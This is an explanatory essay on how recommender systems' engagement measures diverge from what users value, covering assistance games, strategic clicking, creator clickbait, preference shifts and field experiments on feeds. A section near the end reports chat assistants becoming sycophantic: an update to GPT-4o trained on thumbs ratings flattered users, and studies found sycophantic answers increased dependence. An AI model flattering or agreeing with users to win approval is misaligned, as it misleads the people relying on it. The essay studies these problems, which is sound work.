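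In an *assistance game*, a person and a helper share the same reward, but only the person knows what that reward depends on. The helper has to learn this by watching and interacting with the person. Meanwhile, it maximises the reward it expects given its uncertainty, instead of treating a proxy as the goal. Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell, Pieter Abbeel and Anca Dragan introduced these games in 2016 under the name cooperative inverse reinforcement learning.

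The helper's uncertainty gives it a reason to consult the user. Suppose the next video has a 60% chance of being worth 2 to her and a 40% chance of being worth −2. Playing it is worth 0.4 on average, and stopping is worth 0. If the helper pauses and lets her decide, and she accepts only videos she wants, the average is 1.2. The same four researchers later used this reasoning to show why an uncertain robot might let a person switch it off.

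But the value of consulting her depends on how she decides. Pausing is worth 0.8 if she accepts half of the videos that are bad for her, but only 0.4, the same as playing the video without asking, if she accepts all of them. To learn from her answers, the helper must also know how often she accepts bad videos. If she accepts half of them, a "yes" means there is a 75% chance that the video is good for her, but a helper that assumes she never accepts bad videos will treat every "yes" as proof that the video is good.

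Assistance games therefore don't avoid the identification problem, since the helper still can't tell Ruth from Colin by session length. But unlike a system that treats session length as its goal, the helper has a reason to look for another kind of evidence. The original version of the game also assumes that the person's goal is fixed from the start, so nothing the helper shows her can change what she wants.

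## How users, creators and tastes respond to the measure

The link between a click and the user's utility, treated as fixed so far, can change once a platform ranks by clicks. Users who know that their clicks shape the feed may click to influence what it recommends next. Creators make what the ranking rewards, and the feed may change what people like.

### Clicking to be understood

In a study of a music player, one participant gave a thumbs-up to a Blink-182 song they hated. They loved the band and punk in general, and wanted to hear more of both. A program that treats a thumbs-up as enjoyment of the song would wrongly infer that they liked it, even though the participant was trying to help the program.

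Most systems assume that people's reactions depend on the item they see and not on the algorithm that chose it. *User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms* (Cen, Ilyas and Mądry, 2023) calls this assumption *exogeneity*. *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (Cen, Ilyas and colleagues, 2024) tested it on 657 people recruited online, who each listened to songs in two five-minute sessions. The player chose songs at random regardless of what the listener did, so differences in the music could not explain differences in behaviour.

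The researchers varied only what they told participants. Half expected personal recommendations at the end, and half believed the study was about the general public's taste. Before the second session, some read that the algorithm would give more weight to likes and dislikes, others that it would give more to listening time, and the rest got no such information.

People who had read about likes rated 11.7 songs on average, compared with 6.4 for people who had read about listening time. The second group also rated about three fewer songs than people who got no information. Mentioning likes might have prompted the first group to rate more songs, but it wouldn't explain the second group's lower average, because the instructions about listening time didn't mention likes.

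Expecting recommendations also led people to rate 3.6 more songs, skip 3.0 more within the first five seconds and spend less time on each. They seem to have given up some listening to teach the player what they liked. They also appeared to vary their listening time more from song to song when they thought it counted, but this result wasn't statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

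Afterwards, the researchers asked participants whether they ever try to "talk" to their own algorithms or hide things from them. They had ChatGPT classify the answers in ten separate sessions. On average, it classified 47% of participants as clearly adapting their behaviour and 28% as not doing so, with the rest unclear. The 47% is a rough figure, with a standard deviation of 19 percentage points.

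*Modeling Recommender Ecosystems* (2023) takes the opposite view, that most users don't behave strategically and that any who do will do so in limited and generally cooperative ways. The experiment doesn't refute this, because it measured average effects, which don't show how many participants adapted. Participants were also told how the algorithm worked, which real platforms rarely explain so plainly. But the experiment shows that a small change in what people believe about an algorithm can change their clicks a lot, even when the songs remain random.

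This makes it harder to compare two algorithms by the clicks they get. Cen and colleagues point out that a new algorithm might get more likes because users enjoy its suggestions less and are trying to change what it suggests.

### Exaggerating to avoid a mistake

*Recommending to Strategic Users* (Haupt, Hadfield-Menell and Podimata, 2023) models a platform whose goals are identical to its users'. The platform sets a rule for turning behaviour into recommendations. A new user who knows the rule samples a trial selection, and the platform then applies the rule to decide what to serve her afterwards.

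Suppose Nadia likes folk music and also likes most hits. Her trial contains a hit she would enjoy, a folk song she would enjoy and a folk song she would dislike. Playing a song she enjoys is worth 1, and playing the other is worth −1. A folk feed afterwards is worth 10 more to her than a feed of hits. With an invented rule, her options might be:

| What she plays in the trial | Enjoyment now | Chance of a folk feed | Expected total |
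|---|---|---|---|
| The two songs she likes | 2 | 60% | 8 |
| Only the folk song she likes | 1 | 75% | 8.5 |
| Both folk songs | 0 | 90% | 9 |

Her best choice is to skip a song she likes and sit through one she doesn't. If the folk feed were worth only 5 more, the totals would be 5, 4.75 and 4.5, and she would do best to play what she enjoys. Haupt and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild conditions, some users will distort their choices if they care enough about future recommendations. People with minority tastes may avoid mainstream content altogether so that the platform doesn't classify them with the majority.

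Such behaviour can also hurt other people with the same tastes. If most folk lovers skip hits, the platform will conclude that folk lovers dislike hits, and it will mistake a folk lover who plays one for someone with different tastes. The paper proves, for the case of two kinds of user, that each member of a group would be at least as well off if the others in it clicked honestly.

Because Nadia clicks strategically, her clicks are better evidence of which feed she wants than honest clicks would be, but worse evidence of which songs she enjoyed. In the model, a platform that anticipates strategic clicking serves its users at least as well as one that takes clicks at face value. But it needs to know how common each taste is, and most of the data it could use to learn this come from people who are already clicking strategically.

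The same researchers surveyed 100 TikTok users in the United States, and about 60% said they did things to influence their feeds. The respondents came from a site for paid online tasks and were older than typical TikTok users, so the percentage may not hold for all TikTok users. Some influenced their feeds without meaning to. One understood that they kept getting a certain kind of video because they watched them, but said they nearly always "get sucked into watching them".

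### What it costs to steer a feed

*The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* calculates what a user has to give up to get better recommendations. In its model, the user's rational self decides only whether to start an item, and the algorithm maximises engagement. Even a well-meaning platform might do this if it mistook engagement for utility.

Suppose a documentary is worth 5 to a user and she watches it for 4 minutes on average, while a drama clip is worth 4 and she watches it for 10. The algorithm will show her drama. To get documentaries instead, she has to accept fewer than 40% of the drama clips she is offered, which brings their average viewing time below 4 minutes.

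Her influence also depends on other people. If enough users really do prefer drama, the algorithm will start by assuming that she does too. She then has to refuse the first clip to show that she is different, which costs her 4. After that she gets documentaries and gains 1 on each item. Over five items, accepting drama gives her 5 × 4 = 20, and refusing the first clip gives her 4 × 5 = 20. Steering therefore pays only if she looks more than five items ahead. In general, if the tempting item is worth r(a) and the better one r(b), the critical horizon is

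r(b)/(r(b) − r(a)).

If drama were worth 4.9 to her, she would have to look 50 items ahead to turn it down. A user who doesn't look far enough ahead will accept the drama every time, so the algorithm will keep showing it to her.

A button that signals disinterest makes this easier, because the user no longer has to communicate entirely through what she watches. Suppose pressing it is a minor inconvenience that reduces the value she gets by 0.1. She can then press it and still watch nearly 40% of the drama clips, so the first item is worth about 0.4 × 4 − 0.1 = 1.5 to her on average instead of nothing. The critical horizon falls from 5 items to 3.5.

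These theoretical results assume that the rational self has complete control over whether to start an item. In Kleinberg and colleagues' session model, by contrast, a user starts a moreish item before her forward-looking self has considered it. A refusal is good evidence of what a user wants on reflection, because impulse would have led her to accept, but the people who most need to steer their feeds may be the least able to refuse.

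### Creators make what the ranking rewards

Creators adapt too. *Clickbait vs. Quality* (Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier, 2024) models creators who compete to have a platform recommend their work. Each creator decides how much effort to put into quality and how much into gaming tricks such as clickbait. Both raise engagement. Tricks do so with less effort, but they make the item worse for the viewer, while quality makes it better. From the items the viewer would be willing to watch, the platform recommends the one that would get the most engagement.

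Suppose a plain video is worth 1 to a viewer, each unit of quality adds 1 and each unit of tricks subtracts 1. The video's engagement score is quality plus tricks, and tricks take almost no effort to add. A creator who puts in no quality can add one unit of tricks before the video's value to the viewer falls to 0, for a score of 1. A creator who puts in two units of quality can add three units of tricks, for a score of 5. The better-made video wins, but it is also worth 0 to the viewer, because the tricks cancel both the added quality and the value of the plain video.

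This explains the paper's main result, that higher-quality content also tends to use more gaming tricks. The best-made content can include the most tricks without losing its audience. Immorlica and colleagues also found a positive correlation between quality and tricks in a set of Twitter data, although it could have other causes, such as skilled writers being good at both.

Ranking by engagement can leave viewers worse off than choosing videos at random. If every watchable video has the same chance of being shown, creators in this example have no reason to invest in quality or tricks, so each video is worth 1 to the viewer instead of 0. The paper proves that viewers can also be worse off than under random choice in its general model. It also proves that ranking by engagement can produce less engagement than ranking by quality, though it notes that platforms often can't identify quality from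 the data they have.

More surprisingly, raising the cost of tricks can lower the average quality of what people watch. Creators competing on engagement invest in quality partly so that they can use tricks, so when tricks cost more, they have less left to invest in quality. Suppose two creators compete for a recommendation worth 1, and quality costs 0.25 per unit. At equilibrium, the average quality of the winning video is about 2.7 if tricks are free and about 1.6 if they cost 0.1 per unit.

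Once creators respond in this way, engagement becomes much less informative about utility. If nobody used tricks, a video with an engagement score of 2 would have a utility of 3 for the viewer, and one with a score of 5 would have a utility of 6. When tricks take almost no effort, videos with either score have a utility of about zero.

The model also assumes that viewers can judge an item before they consume it, so they never get negative value from it. Real clickbait often works because viewers can't judge it beforehand, so the damage could be greater than in the model.

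### When tastes move

A feed could also change what its users want. Agarwal and Brown, in *Diversified Recommendations for Agents with Adaptive Preferences*, study a user whose choices from a menu depend partly on what she has already consumed on the platform. If conspiracy videos rise from 5% to 50% of someone's clicks in a month, the platform may have discovered an interest he always had or created a new one. His clicks may accurately reflect his present tastes in either case, but they don't show how he acquired them.

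*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) sets out a formal framework for such cases. It has a separate reward function for each state of mind the person could be in, and the system's actions can move the person from one state to another.

In their main example, a system can show conspiracy content to Bob or leave him alone. In his original state of mind, each showing is worth −100 to him. But the first one turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and for a conspiracy theorist each showing is worth 100. If leaving him alone is worth 0, the value of showing him the content three times depends on who is judging:

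| Standpoint | Value of three showings |
|---|---|
| Bob's original tastes | −300 |
| Bob's tastes at the time of each showing | 100 |
| Bob's tastes afterwards | 300 |

Carroll and colleagues call a case *normatively ambiguous* if no policy is best under every reward function the person could come to have. In such a case, "Bob's utility" has no definite value until someone specifies a date or standpoint.

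A system that plans ahead to maximise clicks in effect chooses the middle row, because each click comes from the user as he is then. It will accept the initial loss of 100 to make the user easier to please. A system that looks only one step ahead would not change Bob, but the paper warns that short horizons can create other incentives to influence people.

Judging everything by the user's original tastes has problems too. If Bob already believes in conspiracies when he joins, the system will keep showing him conspiracy content and give him no chance to grow out of it. We can't tell from the scores alone which standpoint is right, because someone who hates opera at first and comes to love it could have the same scores as Bob, and in that case the influence may seem desirable.

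The evidence here that a recommender could have such effects comes from simulations. *Mitigating Problematic Social Media Use through Paired Recommender Systems with Contrasting Objectives*, by Livella, Bolis and colleagues (2026), simulated users who choose partly by habit and partly by planning, with 200 runs of 100,000 steps for each kind of user. When the recommender maximised engagement, users for whom most content was addictive mostly fell into addiction-like habits, while those for whom most content wasn't addictive gradually left. Adding a second module that discouraged long use substantially reduced the addiction-like behaviour. But the simulated users were vulnerable by design, so the results can't show how many real people are.

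*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) proposes predicting, before deployment, how a recommender would change people's preferences, and penalising unwanted changes during training. It identifies unwanted changes by comparing users' predicted tastes with reference points, such as the tastes they started with. In tests averaged over 1,000 simulated trajectories, penalised systems stayed closer to these reference points. The method learns from data how preferences change, so researchers could in principle apply it to real users, but somebody would still have to choose the reference points.

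Asking a user the next morning whether her evening was well spent runs into the same difficulty. It settles when to ask, but a feed that has changed her tastes overnight may also have changed her answer. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of choosing the standpoint from which to judge, and find that each either permits influence that seems objectionable or is so cautious that it would often have the system do nothing. They are still fairly hopeful, because people manage to help friends whose wishes change without a theory of which wishes count.

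## Measured gaps between engagement and what people value

The models show that engagement and utility can diverge, but not how often or by how much. To measure that, researchers need a record of what people did and a better indication of what it was worth to them, such as a survey answer, the payment they would accept to go without it, or how they fared later. These indications also have errors, which sometimes matter as much as the errors in clicks.

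### Worse search results and better figures

Web search is an unusually clear case, because most people who search want to find something and leave. In *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (2012), Ron Kohavi and colleagues at Microsoft describe an experiment in which a bug made Bing show some users very poor results. Queries per user rose by more than 10% and revenue per user by more than 30%. People kept searching because they hadn't found what they wanted, and they clicked more adverts because the ordinary links were so bad.

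Both figures were important measures of success at Bing. Kohavi and colleagues explained the problem by expressing total queries as the number of users multiplied by visits per user and queries per visit. Suppose 100 users each make ten visits a month with two queries per visit, for a total of 2,000 queries. If worse results raise queries per visit to 2.2, the total rises to 2,200. If users then get fed up and make only eight visits a month, it falls to 1,760, but a short experiment may end before that happens.

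Most of the harm in the session model comes from impulse, but Bing's users had no trouble with self-control. They had to work harder for the same answer, like the viewer of the padded series on fixing a tap. The bug was an extreme change that nobody would have made on purpose, so ordinary changes to a search engine may rarely have such perverse effects. Still, a team that judged the bug by those two figures would have kept it.

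### Twitter's ranking and what its users asked for

People come to a feed with less definite goals, so researchers usually have to ask them what they want. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared Twitter's ranking with a plain list of the latest tweets from the accounts each person followed. In February 2023, the researchers recruited 806 American users and collected the first ten tweets each system would have shown them. Participants then answered questions about all of these tweets, with the two lists mixed in random order.

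One question was whether they wanted to see tweets like this one when they used Twitter. Tweets from the ranking scored higher by 0.06 *standard deviations*, a unit based on how widely the scores vary. If the scores follow a bell curve, a tweet from the ranking would outscore one from the plain list about 52% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no difference. With a difference of 0.2 standard deviations, it would do so 56% of the time.

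People wanted the ranking's political tweets less than those in the plain list, by 0.18 standard deviations. Of the political tweets the ranking chose, 62% expressed anger, compared with 52% in the plain list. Overall, people wanted the ranked tweets only slightly more than those in the plain list, yet Twitter's own experiments had found that the ranking made people spend more time on the site.

Milli and colleagues had expected the ranking to leave readers happier and less angry, because companies test whether a new ranking brings users back. Readers reported feeling slightly happier, by 0.12 standard deviations, but also angrier, by 0.27, so testing for return visits evidently doesn't always produce a calmer feed.

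The participants came from a site for paid online tasks, and they were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users overall. Unlike people scrolling normally, they also had to judge each tweet in turn. Ranking by what people say they want may also have faults. When the researchers re-ranked the roughly twenty tweets by each person's answers, the feed was less angry and less partisan, but mostly because it had fewer tweets from the other political side. Hostility towards that side stayed about the same.

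*Automating Automaticity* (2023), by Amanda Agan, Diag Davenport, Jens Ludwig and Sendhil Mullainathan, looks at whether the gap depends on how much thought goes into a choice. It compares Facebook's News Feed, where people react to posts fairly automatically, with its friend suggestions, where people choose more deliberately. In the United States and India, the News Feed favoured posts by friends of the user's own race or religion, but the researchers found no detectable bias of this kind in the friend suggestions. In a laboratory experiment, algorithms trained on more automatic choices were also more biased.

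The two Facebook systems differ in other ways, so the comparison can't prove that automatic behaviour caused the bias. Milli and colleagues also report the opposite result for politics, where deliberate answers produced a more one-sided feed than engagement did. People may prefer their own political side on reflection as well as on impulse.

### Longer experiments on feeds

The Twitter audit captured a single moment. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) assigned people to the ranked or chronological feed for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023, and 4,965 of them completed the study. Among those who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the ranked one raised an index of engagement by 0.14 standard deviations. The switch had no significant effect on their well-being, and neither did turning the ranking off for people who were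 used to it.

More use with no detectable gain in well-being is weak evidence that much of the extra use was worth little, because life satisfaction may hardly respond to the quality of one app's feed. The experiment also shows that the chronological feed isn't a neutral standard. People began following conservative activists whom the ranking had shown them, and kept following them after switching the ranking off. The chronological feed in the Twitter audit may likewise have included accounts that users found through the ranking.

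Northwestern University's *'Diversifying' social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026) describes an experiment on Bluesky, a network that lets outsiders build feeds. The researchers assigned 2,000 users to one of three feeds for the eight weeks around the 2024 US election. The one that ranked posts by predicted engagement contained about 37% more moral outrage and political content than the chronological feed before the election, and nearly 80% more afterwards. The third feed gave less space to toxic posts and to people who post constantly. After the election, its users reported enjoying Bluesky more than the engagement feed's users did.

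This is fairly direct evidence that ranking by engagement can make a feed less enjoyable. But the engagement feed didn't significantly change how much people posted, liked or shared, so the experiment doesn't show that they did more of something they enjoyed less. Bluesky's users also lean left, and many of them were presumably unhappy about the election result whichever feed they had.

### Clicking on things one dislikes

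People often dislike what they click on. *Interaction-Grounded Learning for Recommender Systems*, a 2022 workshop paper by Maghakian, Panaganti and colleagues, cites laboratory studies of news reading and Spotify listening in which people disliked half of the content they had clicked on. The paper's own data come from an image recommender with hundreds of millions of users, who could click, like, dislike or do nothing.

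One of the algorithms they tested had to infer which reactions meant that a user was satisfied. It classified people as either satisfied or not, with no category for indifference, and sometimes treated dislikes as a sign of satisfaction because dislikes, like likes, are rare. Compared with the company's existing system, it got almost the same number of clicks, about 5% fewer likes and roughly 34% more dislikes (with an estimated range of 14% to 56%). A team that looked only at clicks would have had no reason to prefer either system.

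Some posts attract clicks because they are unpleasant. *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues, 2025) reports a six-week experiment in 2022 with 742 users of Facebook, Twitter and YouTube. For some of them, a browser extension hid rude and hostile posts, about 7% of what they would have seen. Their time on Facebook fell by 9%, or 1.3 minutes a day, and an index of their engagement across the three sites fell by 0.054 standard deviations. Under revealed preference, these drops would mean that the extension made them worse off.

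But someone may hate seeing a toxic post and still be unable to resist reading the comments under it. To test this, the researchers showed posts to another 4,120 people and asked how much they would need to be paid to read similar posts later. Those who saw more toxic posts were 18% more likely to open the comments. People seemed to want more money for hateful posts than for neutral ones, though the evidence was only suggestive. Profanity made no significant difference to the payment, and readers found the profane post more entertaining than a cleaner one. The extra clicks alone wouldn't show which posts people minded.

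Hiding toxic posts may even do harm. *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar experiment with 664 people on Facebook, X and Reddit. After six weeks, symptoms of anxiety and depression were 0.15 standard deviations worse among people with the toxicity filter, and the share with at least moderate symptoms was 12 percentage points higher. Hiding a similar number of other posts at random had no such effect.

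The filter also made people lonelier, and it did more harm to those whose feeds contained more posts from peers. The researchers think it removed contact with friends and political allies along with the hostility. The evidence is a single working paper from July 2026 with a modest sample. If it is right, though, the fall in engagement in the 2022 experiment may have reflected a real loss, and a helper that hid everything its user called unpleasant could leave her worse off.

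### Paying people to leave

Economists often measure how much people value something by asking how much money they would accept to give it up. For *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Hunt Allcott, Luca Braghieri, Sarah Eichmeyer and Matthew Gentzkow paid Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections. The median user wanted about $100 to do so. Those who left freed up about an hour a day and reported well-being 0.09 standard deviations higher than those who stayed. Afterwards, they used Facebook less than before and asked for up to 14% less money to leave it again.

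The two measures give different answers on whether Facebook was good for its users. The $100 payment suggests it was worth a lot to them, while the survey suggests they felt slightly better without it. The payment people ask for is a choice, and they may misjudge what life without the site would be like. The lower price after four weeks away suggests some had misjudged this. But the survey may not measure everything people reasonably care about. For example, those who left knew less about the news.

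*The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (2025) reports a much larger experiment by Allcott and colleagues, conducted before the 2020 election. Compared with one week away, six weeks away from Facebook improved an index of happiness, depression and anxiety by 0.06 standard deviations, and six weeks away from Instagram improved it by 0.04. These average effects are small, and they come from a period when short videos by strangers took up much less of either site.

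Anyone who quits a platform on their own misses what everyone else is doing there. Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues therefore asked US college students how much they would value having other students leave TikTok or Instagram too. According to *I'll pay money to get rid of social media*, an essay about the research, students would pay an average of $24 to eliminate TikTok and $6 to eliminate Instagram. Counting non-users as well, 57% would prefer a world without TikTok and 58% a world without Instagram. The Hamilton Project's *Product market traps in social media* (2026) calls this a "product market trap".

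Someone can use a product every day and still wish it didn't exist. Suppose a world without TikTok is worth $0 to a student, using it while everyone else does is worth −$20, and being the only one to leave is worth −$80. She would need $60 to leave alone, but she would pay $20 for everyone to leave. A platform that took the $60 as TikTok's value to her would conclude that she benefits from its existence, when it makes her $20 worse off.

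She may not have a problem with self-control. Using TikTok is the right choice given that everyone else is on it, and she might say so the next morning. Her clicks reflect a choice between using TikTok and being the only one to leave, so they don't show whether she would prefer a world without it. The study's main weakness is that students had to imagine such a world. Their dislike of TikTok might also include a belief that it is bad for other people.

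*Digital Addiction* (2022), by Allcott, Gentzkow and Lena Song, deals with self-control more directly. In an experiment with about 2,000 smartphone users, some received a tool for setting daily limits on their own use of social media apps. They got no reward for using it, but according to The Hamilton Project, 89% did, their social media use fell persistently, and they were willing to pay to keep the tool after the experiment. If their earlier use had been exactly what they wanted, the tool would have been worth nothing to them.

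The researchers estimate from an economic model that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use. That falls between the overruns in the session model, which were 20% of Ruth's viewing and 60% of Colin's, though the two models define the excess differently. The 31% depends much more on the researchers' assumptions than the 89% does. The researchers also found that people were partly unaware of their self-control problems, which is evidence against the session model's assumption that users correctly predict what a visit will be worth.

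### When users approve of a chat assistant

Chat assistants have a similar problem with ratings. Users can give an answer a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down, and companies use these ratings to train their models. Pressing a button takes more thought than letting a video run to the end, but the rating still records an immediate reaction, before the user has acted on the advice.

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and it began withdrawing the update three days later. The new version was *sycophantic*, meaning it flattered people and agreed with them too readily. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that it had added a training signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main signal that kept sycophancy in check.

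The update had done well in OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway, a decision it later called wrong. An engineering team can raise moreishness in much the same way, because each experiment looks like a success. But OpenAI changed several things at once and published no estimate of how much the ratings contributed, so we can't determine the size of their effect from its account.

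In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Myra Cheng and colleagues found that eleven leading models endorsed users' actions 50% more often than people did. They also ran two experiments with 1,604 participants, some of whom discussed a real conflict from their lives with an assistant. Participants who got sycophantic answers became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. Yet they rated the answers as better, trusted the assistant more and were more willing to use it again.

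Here approval and return visits were both higher for the version that seems to have served people worse. But the researchers measured what participants intended to do about the conflict, not what they did, and some participants may have been in the right.

In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Mrinank Sharma and colleagues used an AI system to classify 1.5 million real conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude by whether they might distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. Fewer than one in a thousand conversations carried a severe risk. Users gave a thumbs-up more often in conversations with a moderate or severe risk than in others.

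The pattern changed when there were signs that the distortion had happened. Ratings were lower than average when users seemed to have acted against their own values or sent messages they later regretted, but stayed high when users seemed to have adopted a false belief. A later rating can therefore correct an earlier one if people find out that something went wrong, but false beliefs often prevent them from finding out. Few users rate their conversations, so those who do may not be typical.

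Some studies compare people's opinions with a checkable outcome. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2025), Hamsa Bastani and colleagues gave Turkish high school students an AI assistant while they practised maths. These students scored 48% higher in practice than students without it. On a later exam without the assistant, they scored 17% lower than students who had never had it, but they didn't think they had learned less. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided the harm.

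Even experts can misjudge whether a tool has helped them. The research organisation METR had 16 experienced programmers complete 246 tasks, randomly allowing or forbidding AI on each one. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), Joel Becker and colleagues report that the tasks took 19% longer with AI, although the programmers believed afterwards that it had made them about 20% faster. The tools have improved a lot since then, so the slowdown is probably out of date, but a platform that relied on users' opinions instead of clicks could still be misled by the same kind of mistake.

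### The case that the gap is small

An engineer who works on Netflix's recommender made the opposing case in a reply to Vendrov and Nixon's essay. The engineer was certain that people would prefer Netflix's or YouTube's recommendations to random ones, and thought the systems were already aligned with their users in this basic sense. The engineer also did not know how anyone would measure alignment, and without a measure it would be impossible to tell whether a change was an improvement.

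The point about random recommendations is almost certainly right, because most of a large catalogue is useless to any one person, and clicks are a good way to find out who likes football and who likes cooking. But for the same reason, a random selection is easy to beat. Another reader, who was trying to turn off YouTube's recommendations because they ended up watching more than they wanted, suggested asking whether a recommender leaves its users better off than having none. That standard is also low, since Colin's feed would meet it despite its long overrun.

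Measurement is harder. The engineer gave the example of people who say they want uplifting documentaries and then watch reality crime shows. If Netflix recommended what they asked for and more of them cancelled, it would be unclear whether they truly preferred not to subscribe. People usually put more thought into cancelling than into watching another episode, so the cancellations would be a reason to doubt what they had said. But a subscriber might also cancel because she had enjoyed the documentaries and no longer felt drawn back every evening.

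The engineer added that Netflix earns its money from subscriptions, so it has a financial reason to offer what people will pay for. This affects its incentives more than its information. It would also help if people's spending reflected their considered wishes better than their viewing does, which seems likely for a monthly fee but is hard to check.

There is also evidence that engagement and other goals needn't conflict much. Maghakian and colleagues studied one company's existing image recommender, which combined several signals by hand. It got more clicks than a system that directly maximised clicks, and more likes than one that directly maximised likes.

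Moehring (2023), in *Personalized Rankings and User Engagement*, estimates how many comments Reddit's largest politics community would lose by promoting more credible news sources. Ranking only for comments on credible sources would reduce the total number of comments by 5%. A compromise between that and maximising engagement would reduce it by 2% and raise the credible share of the average user's comments by 6.8 percentage points. Readers who already preferred credible sources kept engaging with them even under a ranking that maximised engagement, so the two goals conflicted little for them. These figures come from a statistical model of how users would respond, and a credible publisher isn't necessarily one that a reader values.

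Moving away from maximising engagement can even increase engagement. In *Another algorithm is possible*, Stafford discusses an experiment that gave desktop users alternative rankings on three platforms for six months. Engagement fell on Facebook and Reddit but rose on X. Stafford speculates that X had become so infuriating that people found the new rankings a relief. But people with the new rankings also reported more negative experiences on social media, so the extra time on X may not have been a sign of enjoyment.

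These studies make a single figure for the gap hard to defend. At Bing, the gap was so large that engagement and value moved in opposite directions. It was small for tweets in general and larger for political ones, and it depends on whether researchers ask about a post, a month without the platform or a world without it. The engineer is right that nobody has an agreed measure of alignment. But a team can compare two feeds if several imperfect measures favour the same one, especially when those measures have different faults.

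*Algorithms and Parasitic Content on Social Media* reports a field experiment in which platforms suggested more weight-loss content to users who showed an interest in body positivity. It also describes a planned laboratory experiment that would ask people how much they would pay to exclude certain kinds of content, then show them different simulated feeds, record what they watched and measure their well-being. If someone would pay to avoid weight-loss videos but watches them to the end and feels worse afterwards, her willingness to pay and her well-being both suggest that she would be better off without them, while her viewing time suggests the opposite.

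## What richer behaviour can recover

A platform can't distinguish Ruth from Colin by session length, but it also records when people come back, what they complain about and how they react to different items. Several methods use such records to estimate what users value without asking them. Each one adds an assumption about how value affects behaviour, as Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem implies it must.

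### Visits as evidence of value

In the session model, the forward-looking self decides whether to open the app, because nothing is on the screen yet to tempt the impulsive self. Kleinberg and colleagues therefore suggest looking at "value-driven data", such as how many people visit and how often, as well as how long they stay.

One person's visit shows only that she doesn't expect to lose by it. Visits become more informative when users differ in what else they could do with their time. In the paper's example, W, the value of the time an item takes, varies evenly between 0.5 and 1 across users. The span q is 0.5, and more moreish content is also somewhat more valuable, with v = 1 + 0.7p. The model's formulas then give these figures:

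| Moreishness p | Items per visit | Share of users who visit | Items per user, counting those who stay away | Average utility per user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 100% | 2.0 | 0.50 |
| 0.25 | 2.3 | 100% | 2.3 | 0.60 |
| 0.5 | 3.0 | 80% | 2.4 | 0.48 |
| 0.75 | 5.0 | 22% | 1.1 | 0.06 |

As p rises, the people with the best other uses for their time leave first, and the average visit gets longer. A team that maximised visit length would raise p to about 0.8, where almost nobody comes. A team that maximised total items per user would stop at about 0.4, where utility is only about 6% below the best attainable. Counting only visitors would be less useful, because everyone visits at both p = 0 and p = 0.25, even though utility is higher at 0.25.

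This depends on the forward-looking self controlling the decision to visit. Kleinberg and colleagues mention an exception, where people come across a platform's videos inside other apps without having decided to visit. Opening an app out of habit while waiting for a lift is another exception. Visits also can't show whether a student would prefer a world without TikTok.

A platform can also change its design to see how much viewing is impulsive. Suppose an app pauses after the first item and asks whether to continue. Without the pause, Ruth and Colin both continue to a second item 87.5% of the time. If the pause gives control to the forward-looking self, they continue only when they are still interested, which is 75% of the time for Ruth and 50% for Colin. The platform then knows each user's span and can work out the moreishness from the session lengths, but it still doesn't know what an item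 is worth to them.

But Colin may dismiss the pause as automatically as he watches the next clip. He would then continue 87.5% of the time, and the platform would infer that his span is longer than Ruth's. Kleinberg and colleagues acknowledge that conclusions from such design changes depend on the designer's intuition about their effects and "cannot be inferred from data alone".

### The timing of return visits

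Impulse can bring people back to an app as well as keep them there. Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024), in *System-2 Recommenders*, allow for both and try to separate them by how soon people return. Their method takes the times of a user's visits and a numerical description of the items in each one. It uses a *Hawkes process*, a model in which each event temporarily raises the chance of another, as an earthquake does with aftershocks. A visit at time t′ raises the rate of return at a later time t by

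α₁β₁e^(−β₁(t − t′)) + α₂β₂e^(−β₂(t − t′)).

The first term represents impulse and the second represents utility. α₁ and α₂ are the average numbers of further visits that the session triggers through impulse and through utility, and they depend on how well its items match the user's impulsive and considered tastes. β₁ and β₂ measure how quickly the two effects fade. The central assumption is that β₁ is larger than β₂, so impulse brings the user back soon or not at all, while the effect of utility lasts longer.

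Suppose β₁ is 4 per day and β₂ is 1 per day. An evening of gossip clips has α₁ = 0.4 and α₂ = 0.1, and an evening of documentaries has the reverse. Each evening triggers an average of 0.5 further visits. After the gossip, 55% of those visits come within six hours and 9% after more than a day. After the documentaries, both figures are about 30%. The timing of the visits therefore distinguishes the two evenings, although their average number doesn't. Agarwal and colleagues warn against maximising the number of daily users, because a platform might raise that number with moreish sessions that keep triggering quick returns.

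The paper proves that enough data will reveal both sets of tastes if the two effects fade at different speeds, the items vary enough, and what the user sees doesn't depend on when she visited before. The platform can then rank items by the considered tastes alone. Most feeds probably violate the third condition, since they update their recommendations after each visit.

The researchers tested the method only on simulated users whose behaviour followed the model. Ranking by estimated utility reached the highest possible score. Ranking by impulse and utility combined, which stood in for engagement, fell to almost half of that when the two conflicted even slightly. When both effects faded at the same speed, the estimates of the user's tastes were very inaccurate.

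One test used 1,024 batches of 1,000 visits, all from a single simulated user. A real person who opened an app ten times a day would need about 280 years to make that many visits. The paper suggests pooling the records of similar users, which would help, but the platform would first have to know which users are similar.

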